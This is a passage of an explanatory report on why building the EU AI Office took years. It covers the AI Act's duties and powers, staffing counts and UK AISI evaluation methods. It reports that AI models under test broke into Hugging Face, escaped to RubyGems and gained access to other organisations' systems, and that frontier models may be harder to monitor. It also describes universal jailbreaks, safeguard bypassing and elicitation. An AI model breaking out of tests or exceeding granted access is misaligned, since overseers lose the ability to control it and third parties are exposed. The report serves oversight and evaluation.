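# Why building a regulator like the EU AI Office takes years

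## What the EU AI Office must be able to do

The EU AI Office is a directorate inside the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. It enforces the rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which are one part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The Act calls the company that places such a model on the market its provider. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and providers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Office has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

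### What providers owe

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets four duties for providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

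The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to its guidance, the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), systemic risks include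 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

So the provider does the first round of testing and the Office judges it. The Office doesn't have to test every model from scratch, but judging the tests is still demanding. To tell whether a provider used state-of-the-art tools, an official must know what the current state of the art is. A provider that contests its classification will also send the Office a technical argument about how its model compares with the best in the world.

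Most of the relevant providers try to meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. Its chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers, while the chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, says such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so signing does not settle whether a company complies. A company that does not sign must show another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then has to assess individually.

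National authorities enforce the Act against most AI systems (the finished products), but the Commission alone enforces the rules on models. Christoph sees this as an advantage over EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share the work and some have been criticized for thin resources and inconsistent decisions. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is also much the same across the EU, so it makes little sense to examine it 27 times. But all the necessary expertise has to exist in one place, because no national regulator has the authority to step in if the AI Office cannot inspect a model.

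### The powers, and what each one takes

In a note on what changed in August 2026, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Even these dialogues require officials who can question a lab's engineers about their own tests.

If they fail, the next step is usually a request for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to send one.

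Requesting information probably takes the fewest resources of any of the Office's powers. But the Office still needs staff who know which test records a lab is likely to hold, so that they can specify what to request and notice what is missing from the reply. A fine for incomplete answers will not deter a company if nobody can spot its omissions. The Office also needs secure systems for storing the replies, because they will contain trade secrets that it must keep confidential.

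Article 92 also lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It may request access through APIs (the interfaces through which software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". For these evaluations, the Office needs people who can test models, useful tests, computing time, and secure storage for results that might, for instance, describe how to attack a power grid. It also needs rules on how to run evaluations and select experts, which the Act requires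 the Commission to adopt separately.

Once the Office has found a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally "requests", but a provider that fails to comply can face a fine. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

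The Commission can require measures to mitigate a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". An Office that can neither run nor commission an evaluation therefore cannot order a safety fix under that clause. It would have to rely on paperwork, fines and voluntary commitments, or take the drastic step of removing the model from the market. Even after a successful evaluation, the Office has to know which fix would work and check that the company has made it.

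Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph puts 3% at more than EUR 9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, but the current text of Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to those breaches too. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. From the first test onwards, the Office therefore needs lawyers and a record of evidence that can withstand a legal challenge from a well-funded company.

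The AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules against some models, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model, so a version launched today may still be covered by this grace period. Finding out whether it is can require unpublished technical details.

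### Three depths of inspection

Articles 91 and 92 of the Act allow inspections at three depths, though the Act itself does not rank them by depth. The inspector's work is very different at each one.

The shallowest method is reading documents. Officials learn what the company tested, found and concluded. They learn about the model only from tests the company chose, so this method works best when they know which tests a careful lab would have run.

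Testing from outside gives the Office its own evidence. Inspectors send the model tasks through an API, much as a customer might, and record what it does. But the company's filters may affect what passes between the inspectors and the model. The model may also perform poorly because the inspectors did not know how to get the best out of it, and they would then miss a dangerous ability.

With deeper access, beyond the interface, inspectors might read source code, compare the model with and without its safeguards, or study its weights, the parameters that store what it learned in training. Article 92 names source code but not weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them, though a provider could well dispute that. Inspection at this depth requires specialists, who are scarce, and security comparable to the lab's own, since anyone who steals the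 weights has a copy of the model.

### Can the Office inspect a model before its release?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Because the intrusion came from a test and not from a product on sale, it gave practical importance to what had seemed like a question for lawyers, whether the Office must wait until a model is released before it can act.

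Published accounts disagree on whether the Commission can evaluate AI models before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can. In its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads the Act as covering only models that a company has placed on the EU market.

The text mostly supports the IAPP. The Office has no general power to inspect a model before release. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(63) defines these to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties apply once the company places the model on the market. Nothing in Articles 91 to 93 requires a provider to submit a model for approval or wait for a test result. The legislators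 included such a rule in the Omnibus for certain high-risk AI systems, but did not write one for models.

A model can be "placed on the market" before what most people would call a release. The European Commission counts internal use as placing on the market, at least where it is essential for a product or service offered to others in the Union or affects people's rights there. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes further for models with systemic risk, stating that the exception for purely internal processes does not apply when a provider builds such a model into its own system and puts that system into service. A lab that uses an unreleased frontier model in its own business might therefore already be subject to the Act, although it is unclear how far this holds for a company whose staff and servers are all in the United States.

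The Commission's rule on pre-training runs may also help the Office. If every version from one run is the same model, the Office arguably already has the power to evaluate an unreleased version of a model on sale in Europe. This is an inference from guidance, which does not bind the Court of Justice.

The Office should at least know which large models are coming. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will, and the Commission expects companies to make that estimate before a large training run begins. Under the guidance, the systemic-risk duties start when a model meets the capability condition, which can happen during training. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes models still in development, and a provider that wanted to keep inspectors out would surely cite the definition.

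In the Hugging Face case, the Office could not have compelled anything in July because its powers began on 2 August. After that date, it has an argument for access if the models OpenAI used descended from a training run whose earlier versions were already on sale in Europe. If the models came from a new run and OpenAI used them only for research, the Office has to rely on OpenAI's cooperation until they reach the market.

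### A wider remit since July 2026

The Office's job grew days before these powers took effect. Under a change by the European Parliament and Council, it has been the only enforcer of the AI Act for two kinds of AI systems since 27 July 2026. The first kind is systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in its corporate group. An airline's chatbot that runs on a licensed model stays with national authorities. This first kind has exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second kind is systems that are, or form part of, the very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

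The Office has powers over these systems that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to preserve data, and reclaim the costs of enforcement from one that broke the rules. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach involving one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

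The Office is also responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, though the Commission must delegate the tests to outside certification bodies, which the provider pays. This work will come later, because the high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028. The bans on harmful practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot already apply. Cases under these rules could be numerous and public, and they may draw on the same small pool of staff who would otherwise be testing frontier models. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimates that the added tasks require 53 full-time equivalents.

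### Institutional capacity

A legal power is of little use to a body that lacks the means to exercise it. Those means are its institutional capacity, and for the AI Office they have five parts:

- people who understand frontier models, and lawyers who can work with them
- methods and equipment, from the tests themselves to computing time and secure rooms
- money, on terms that allow the Office to hire and buy what it needs
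- outside experts, for skills that it cannot keep in-house
- a legal procedure that turns a finding into a decision

The Office cannot easily make up for a shortage in one part with another. It cannot use money to buy a test for loss of control that no scientist has yet devised, and even an excellent test result is of little use if the Court rejects the way the Office obtained it.

The European Parliament and Council evidently saw the risk, since the Omnibus added a sentence to the Act under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". That sentence begins "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations. The preamble is more specific and calls for enough permanent personnel with in-depth technical expertise, but it does not itself create any posts.

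## How the AI Office was built, 2021 to 2026

The Commission founded the AI Office in January 2024, six months before the AI Act entered into force and two and a half years before the Office's enforcement powers began. The Commission drew up the Office's structure in a few months but took about two years to staff it to the planned level. It announced the Office's lead scientific adviser only days before enforcement started.

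### From the proposal to the opening

The Commission did not plan an AI Office when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its proposal regulated AI systems based on their use and left most enforcement to national authorities. It included no separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and so no staff in Brussels to inspect those models. The European Parliament and the member states added the rules on models in the negotiations that followed. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, halfway between the proposal and the start of enforcement.

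The Commission then moved quickly, and on 24 January 2024 it adopted the decision that founded the Office. Euronews reported on 20 March that recruitment for technical and policy roles had begun in February, and that the Commission would look for a head of the Office once the law had final approval. The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would begin work on 16 June with more than 140 staff.

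The Office was due to open less than five months after the decision that founded it. Being a directorate inside the Commission probably helped, because, unlike a new EU agency, it didn't need its own seat, budget line or founding law.

Two of the AI Office's units do most of the enforcement of the rules on models. As EUbusiness described them at the launch, the Regulation and Compliance unit coordinates enforcement across the EU, contributes to investigations and administers sanctions, and the AI Safety unit identifies the systemic risks of very capable models. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists four more units: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Their names and the Office's list of tasks suggest that these units mostly promote the development and use of AI. Two advisers,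 one for science and one for international affairs, sit outside the units. Any figure for the Office's total staff therefore includes both the people who regulate AI companies and those who promote European AI.

The staff also had to write many of the rules before anyone could enforce them. The encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office* lists 39 tasks for setting up the Act's system of governance between February 2024 and August 2026. It also lists 39 pieces of secondary legislation, 34 kinds of enforcement activity and 18 later evaluations of the law. The two enforcement units are not responsible for all of this work, and some of the legislation has no fixed deadline.

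Rule-writing has continued since enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for assessing how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights. Risto Uuk writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and has publicly called for more staff at the Office.

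### Headcount from 2024 to 2026

The Office did not have 140 people in June 2024 or for a long time afterwards. On 20 December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), wrote in the European Business Review that it had around 85, of whom only around 30 were working specifically on implementing the AI Act.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office had more than 125 staff in September 2025, including 27 "technology specialists" whom the Commission had recruited in two rounds in 2024. The Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought the total to about 160.

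The Office did not reach that number. In May 2026 the Commission's web page still gave its staff as "more than 125", though the page may have been out of date. In June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the Office employed more than 140 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). She was answering his parliamentary question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, which followed revelations about Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. On 30 July, three days before enforcement began, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official's figure of 145.

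The Office thus reached its announced size about two years after its planned opening, just as the Omnibus was giving it more to do. Its growth seems to have slowed as enforcement approached. It gained about 40 people in the nine months to September 2025, or more than four a month, but fewer than 20 in the following ten months, or about two a month. The first rate depends on Voss's count of 85, a critic's estimate, so the actual slowdown may have been milder.

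These figures are also net, so hiring a replacement for someone who leaves doesn't raise the total. Pay, procedure and a citizenship rule all slow the Office's recruitment, and it was losing some staff. Transformer found that at least two had moved to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, during 2025.

### How many people enforce the rules

About half of the 145 people work outside the two enforcement units. The official quoted by Soares counted 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, 72 in total. That is more than twice the 30 or so people Voss counted at the end of 2024, though Voss may not have counted the same group.

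Published figures for the safety unit alone range from 36 to "over 40":

- In June 2026 Virkkunen gave over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.
- On 28 July Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36.
- On 30 July the official's figure was 38.
- Around 1 August Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for both units together, which would leave 37 for safety if compliance had 34.
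- On 27 September the New York Times gave about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The three counts from around the end of July differ by at most two people, which staff turnover or different cut-off days could explain. The New York Times figure is a round number and is compatible with 38. Virkkunen's is harder to reconcile with the others. Either the unit lost several people within weeks, or the parliamentary reply included people whom the later counts left out, such as trainees or recruits who had not yet started. The best figure is probably 38, because an official gave it on a known date with a breakdown by unit.

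Some accounts include only about half of the enforcement staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That figure is close to the size of the compliance unit and seems to leave out the safety unit, whose specialists would have to judge or run any test. Stan's headline leaves out the compliance unit instead.

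These counts exclude 38 extra posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as a team about to start work, but they still depended on the 2027 EU budget.

### How long single pieces took

The lead scientific adviser's job includes helping the Office test and evaluate models. Applications closed in December 2024, according to Transformer. About 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. The Office therefore had to develop its testing without the senior scientist who was supposed to guide it for nearly all of its preparation time.

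The AI Safety unit still had no permanent head in September 2025, fifteen months after the Office's planned opening. In its statement on the start of enforcement, the European Commission named Abate but no head of the unit, so it is unclear when, or whether, the post has been filled. The unit attracted good researchers despite the vacancy. Its first member was Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Transformer also names Simon Möller, formerly of Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, formerly of UK AISI.

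The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 experts to two-year terms on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), 22 months after the Act entered into force. Their subjects include evaluation methods and which models carry systemic risk. Another two months' delay would have left the Office without the panel's formal alerts when its powers began. The panel had held its first meeting by the start of August.

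On the same day, the Commission appointed an Advisory Forum with members from industry, academia and civil society. A body may need several months after its appointment to organise itself. The Forum's members elected their two co-chairs and adopted rules of procedure only at their second meeting, on 16 November 2026, as Uuk reported.

The reporting channels were ready earlier, or at least on time. The Commission had launched a whistleblower tool by 1 December 2025, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. This gave people who work with AI companies a secure way to report violations eight months before the Office could use its full powers to act on them. By the start of August 2026, the Office had added a complaint tool that anyone can use to report AI systems the Office supervises. It had also opened a channel for companies that build on another company's model and suspect its provider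 of breaking the rules. These channels may have arrived on schedule because setting up a web form does not require scarce specialists. The existing staff still have to read the reports and follow them up.

The Commission's slow recruitment, rather than the Act's timetable, explains the long waits for the adviser and the unit head. The Act set the dates on which duties and powers began, and both posts could have been filled well before then.

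### The first four months of enforcement

According to the European Commission, in the year before its powers began, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the Office's approach in this period "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so this is the view from the companies' side.

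The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

Several safety incidents then tested the Office. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission had also acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report about an earlier incident. In May OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. Companies already had to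 report serious incidents in May, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

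By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, no evaluation of a model under Article 92 and no formal case against a model provider, though it may have started work that it has not made public. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market follow the requests for information. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about evaluation results or the computing power used.

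The lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence of a problem, because the Commission needs answers to its questions before it can find a breach, and the company can then reply before any penalty. The lack of an evaluation is slightly stronger evidence. Officials would normally read the documents first, but the summer's incidents gave them a plausible reason to investigate systemic risks directly, at least in models already on the market.

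Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If that is right, the Commission has until early February 2027 to show that it will do more than ask questions.

### Criticism of the pace and the Commission's defence

Voss returned to the subject in a Politico podcast in late September 2026. According to Uuk's summary, he said that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. This was more awkward for the Commission than criticism from the opposition, because Voss belongs to the same German party as its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

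The complaint dated back to at least December 2024, when Voss argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff, according to Transformer. In July 2026 they had just over a third of that. Whether 200 is the right number depends on how many models the Office must examine and how much work each one takes, but the units would have fallen short of even a much lower target.

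The New York Times published a broader critique on 27 September. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, who conducted more than 20 interviews for the article, described the AI Act as a former blueprint that has become a cautionary tale. In Uuk's summary, their article gives several reasons:

- Fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and lawmakers delayed key rules on high-risk AI.
- Limits on staff and money hampered enforcement.
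- The Office is still building the technical knowledge that it needs.
- The break-in at Hugging Face fell into a legal grey area.

The first point applies less to the AI Office's work on models than to the rest of the Act. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules, but the duties for model providers and the powers to enforce them began on the dates legislators had set in 2024. The points about staff and knowledge are more serious for the Office, and the headcount figures support them.

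The Commission has answered that the law is strong enough. In mid-September a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that in early October the EU was still arguing that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of massive fines or even bans. Around the same time, Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

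These replies mainly address legal powers, while much of the criticism is about the capacity to use them. Brando Benifei, an MEP who was a lead negotiator on the Act, accepts the Commission's view of the law. But he told Soares that the Office cannot act immediately unless the Commission supplies more money, more technical skill and political support.

Some evidence supports the Commission. It sent its first requests for information within three weeks, in August, and most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. But such requests are probably the least demanding of its powers. The Commission has itself asked for more people to carry out the new enforcement tasks, so it and its critics do not really disagree about the need for more staff.

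Weak political backing may also cause delay, as Benifei's comment suggests. Shortly before enforcement began, the Commission announced an EUR 890 million fine against Google under a separate EU law on digital markets. Soares reported that President Trump responded by saying the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the Office lacks the staff to open a case or its political leaders prefer to wait, and more recruitment would solve only the staff shortage.

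### Milestones

The months in this table are counted from the founding decision of 24 January 2024. The staff figures cover the whole Office, including the units that do not enforce the rules on models.

| Date | Milestone | Months since founding decision | Staff |
|---|---|---:|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act, without an AI Office | 33 before | – |
| 24 January 2024 | Commission adopts the founding decision | 0 | – |
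| 16 June 2024 | Planned start of the Office's work | 5 | more than 140 planned |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 6 | – |
| December 2024 | Applications close for lead scientific adviser | 11 | about 85 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model providers begin | 18 | – |
| September 2025 | AI Safety unit still has no permanent head | 20 | more than 125 |
| By 1 December 2025 | Whistleblower tool opens | 22 | – |
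| 1 June 2026 | Commission appoints Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum | 28 | more than 140 (June) |
| End of July 2026 | Commission announces lead scientific adviser | 30 | 145 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 30 | – |
| 24 August 2026 | Office sends first formal requests for information | 31 | – |
| Early December 2026 | No fine, model evaluation or formal case announced | 34 | – |

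## What it takes to inspect one frontier model, and then many

The AI Office has not yet announced an evaluation of a frontier model, so the best public evidence of what such an evaluation takes comes from UK AISI, which began testing in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. UK AISI is not a regulator, but the technical work would be much the same for the AI Office.

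An inspection has roughly eight steps. The inspectors agree on access with the company, choose which risks to test, build or adapt the tests, and work to bring out the model's full ability. They compare the model with human experts, repeat the runs, judge what the results mean and write them up.

### Agreeing on access

Before any testing, the inspectors and the company have to agree on which version of the model the inspectors will use, how long they will have it, which safeguards will be switched on, and who may see the results. This takes lawyers to write the terms and engineers who know what access the tests require.

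UK AISI usually works through an API, sometimes before the model is released. In its account of a July 2026 security incident, UK AISI said that, as a trusted partner, it can disable the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. If a model with its filters on fails to attack a network, inspectors can't easily tell whether it lacked the ability or the filters stopped it. A criminal who got past the filters could use whatever ability the model has.

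UK AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular kind of task), and it says this is one reason its tests may underestimate what models can do. The Office could have the same problem. The Code of Practice says companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves open what that means in practice.

The time available for testing a model can be very short. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. The Office could take longer because it would mostly inspect models already on the market, but people would be using those models in the meantime.

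### Choosing the risks

The Commission's examples of systemic risk, from biological incidents to harmful manipulation, give inspectors four broad subjects. UK AISI listed similar test areas in November 2024: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, safeguards, and impacts on society.

These subjects are too broad to test directly, so specialists have to break each one into narrower questions, such as whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a program or help a novice grow a virus. This step needs little equipment, but it needs people who know how attacks happen in practice. If they leave out a risk, the inspection provides no evidence about it, yet outsiders may still take a good result to mean the model is safe overall.

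Inspectors also have to decide when to test again. In October 2024, UK AISI listed several triggers. One was a model beating the previous best scores on general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Another was a significant change after release, such as giving the model web search. UK AISI would also test again if outsiders found a new way to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards, so a model can need another inspection even if its developer has changed nothing.

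### Building the tests

The simplest tests are sets of questions that software can grade. UK AISI has two private sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Scientists have to write and check the questions, but engineers can then reuse them to test many models.

A model that answers questions well may still be of little use in a laboratory, so UK AISI also gives models longer tasks, such as writing full instructions for an experiment. Other AI models grade the instructions from one to ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. UK AISI checked some of these grades by testing the instructions in a laboratory, which requires biologists, laboratory space and permission to handle the materials.

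Manipulation tests need human subjects, and recruiting them takes far longer than sending questions to a model. UK AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about their use of chatbots and ran an experiment comparing conversational AI with internet search. The AI and search increased people's belief in accurate information by almost the same amount.

UK AISI tested models' cyber capabilities in spring 2026 with 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute started with public hacking puzzles but found that they were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

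UK AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they planted none in Zero Energy because they wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network that experts had designed to be secure. According to Constantin, the range took five months to design, build and secure.

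To test safeguards, experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. By December 2025, UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. As safeguards improve, inspectors therefore have to spend longer searching before they can say much about how well the safeguards hold.

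### Bringing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is probably the easiest step to underestimate. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) relies on a scaffold, software that gives it tools and organises its work. Inspectors can make the same model look weak or strong by changing the scaffold, the instructions or the computing time.

UK AISI researchers spent two weeks improving one agent's scaffold (its tools, instructions and structure) without changing the model. The agent's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the computing budget that the unimproved version had used.

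Evaluators measure that budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, gives much more detail and records how the performance of frontier models changed as researchers increased their token budgets.

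A model's cyber ability can be measured as a time horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. An inspector with the smaller budget would have missed most of these models' ability.

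When the token budget is too small, models run out first on long tasks, which need more tokens. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, an earlier range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8% of the narrow cyber tasks also went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million.

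More computing time does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It has tested the link between human task time and computing needs only in cyber and software engineering, so applying the same figures to biology or manipulation would be risky.

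A regulator's best check on a test score is whether performance was still rising when the test ended. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until those methods work, inspectors need enough money to keep an agent running and machine-learning engineers who can improve it.

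### Comparing with experts and repeating the runs

A model's score is hard to interpret without experts' scores for comparison. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on UK AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model that scored 50% would beat the experts on both, though its score might seem mediocre. By late 2025 the best models scored up to about 61% on the biology questions, 60% higher than the experts.

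A more direct method is to compare people who have a model with people who don't. In one UK AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so it is fairly clear that the models helped, but uncertain by how much.

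Comparisons of AI models with human experts on cyber tasks often rely on estimates of how long an expert would take, because timing experts on hundreds of long tasks would be very expensive. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. UK AISI had estimated that a human expert would need about 12 hours. The estimate may be wrong, but probably not by enough to put the human ahead.

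METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has also pointed out that many comparisons with humans stop being useful as models become very good. Once two models both beat every available expert, an inspector can't use the expert score to tell them apart.

The inspectors also have to run each test several times, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. UK AISI normally repeats each task 10 times per model. Ten attempts may be enough when results are averaged over many tasks, but they are quite few for a single range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. The difference could be chance, since two equally able versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

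Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Repeating tests takes more computing time than staff time, and UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves some computing time by ending the repeats where estimates are already precise enough.

### Judging the result

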